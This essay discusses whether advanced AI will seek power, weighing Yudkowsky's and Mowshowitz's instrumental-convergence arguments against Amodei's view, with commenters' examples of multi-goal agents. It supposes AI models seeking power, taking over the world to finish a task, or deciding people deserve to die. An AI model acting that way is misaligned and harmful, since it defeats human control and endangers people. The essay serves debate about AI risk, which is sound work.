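Yudkowsky is right that adding goals doesn't by itself make a machine safer. If more steel means more paperclips and more staples, an agent that wants both has at least as much use for steel as an agent that wants only one. But if one of the added goals is to leave people in control, and it has enough weight, the agent will give up the steel. Yudkowsky's reply therefore depends on the agent having no such goal or giving it too little weight, which Amodei could fairly call a hidden assumption.

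A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post defends Amodei against the charge of making a straw man, but thinks he is wrong to call an agent's single goal a hidden assumption. Suppose an agent wants ten tonnes of staples and as many paperclips as possible. With 20 tonnes of steel, it might make ten tonnes of each. With a million tonnes, it will make 999,990 tonnes of paperclips. The commenter argues that nearly all of a powerful agent's resources will go to whichever of its goals is hardest to satisfy, so it will look single-minded even if it has a hundred goals. On this view, the single goal is a conclusion that people have argued for. The argument works for agents that add up the value of different products, but it doesn't cover an agent that refuses to take the steel, or one that has learned ways of working and isn't trying to maximise anything.

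Mowshowitz thinks that agents of this last kind will not stay that way. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" its psychological complexity and act more or less optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. Another critic argued online that an AI which never converges on seeking power will be too weak for what people want from it, and that someone else could easily build a stronger one which does. A reader replied that a programming agent might see that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing some software, but still just write the software because training has shaped it to do that. This example doesn't answer the critic's second point, but that point is about competition between developers, and it needs evidence that more ruthless systems would be more capable.

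Amodei is far from sure that AI will be safe. He thinks that some of the strange behaviour that training produces will be persistent and destructive, and that this could eventually threaten humanity. A model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players. It might also seek power, without wanting it for any further purpose, because it has picked up the personality of a power-hungry character. None of these depends on power being useful for most goals.

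Mowshowitz and Amodei therefore make claims that researchers can test. If Mowshowitz is right, more capable models should rely less on the characters they learned from human writing and should drop habits that interfere with their goals. If those habits persist, that would be evidence against his prediction, but it would not show that the models were safe, because a paranoid or power-hungry character could persist too.
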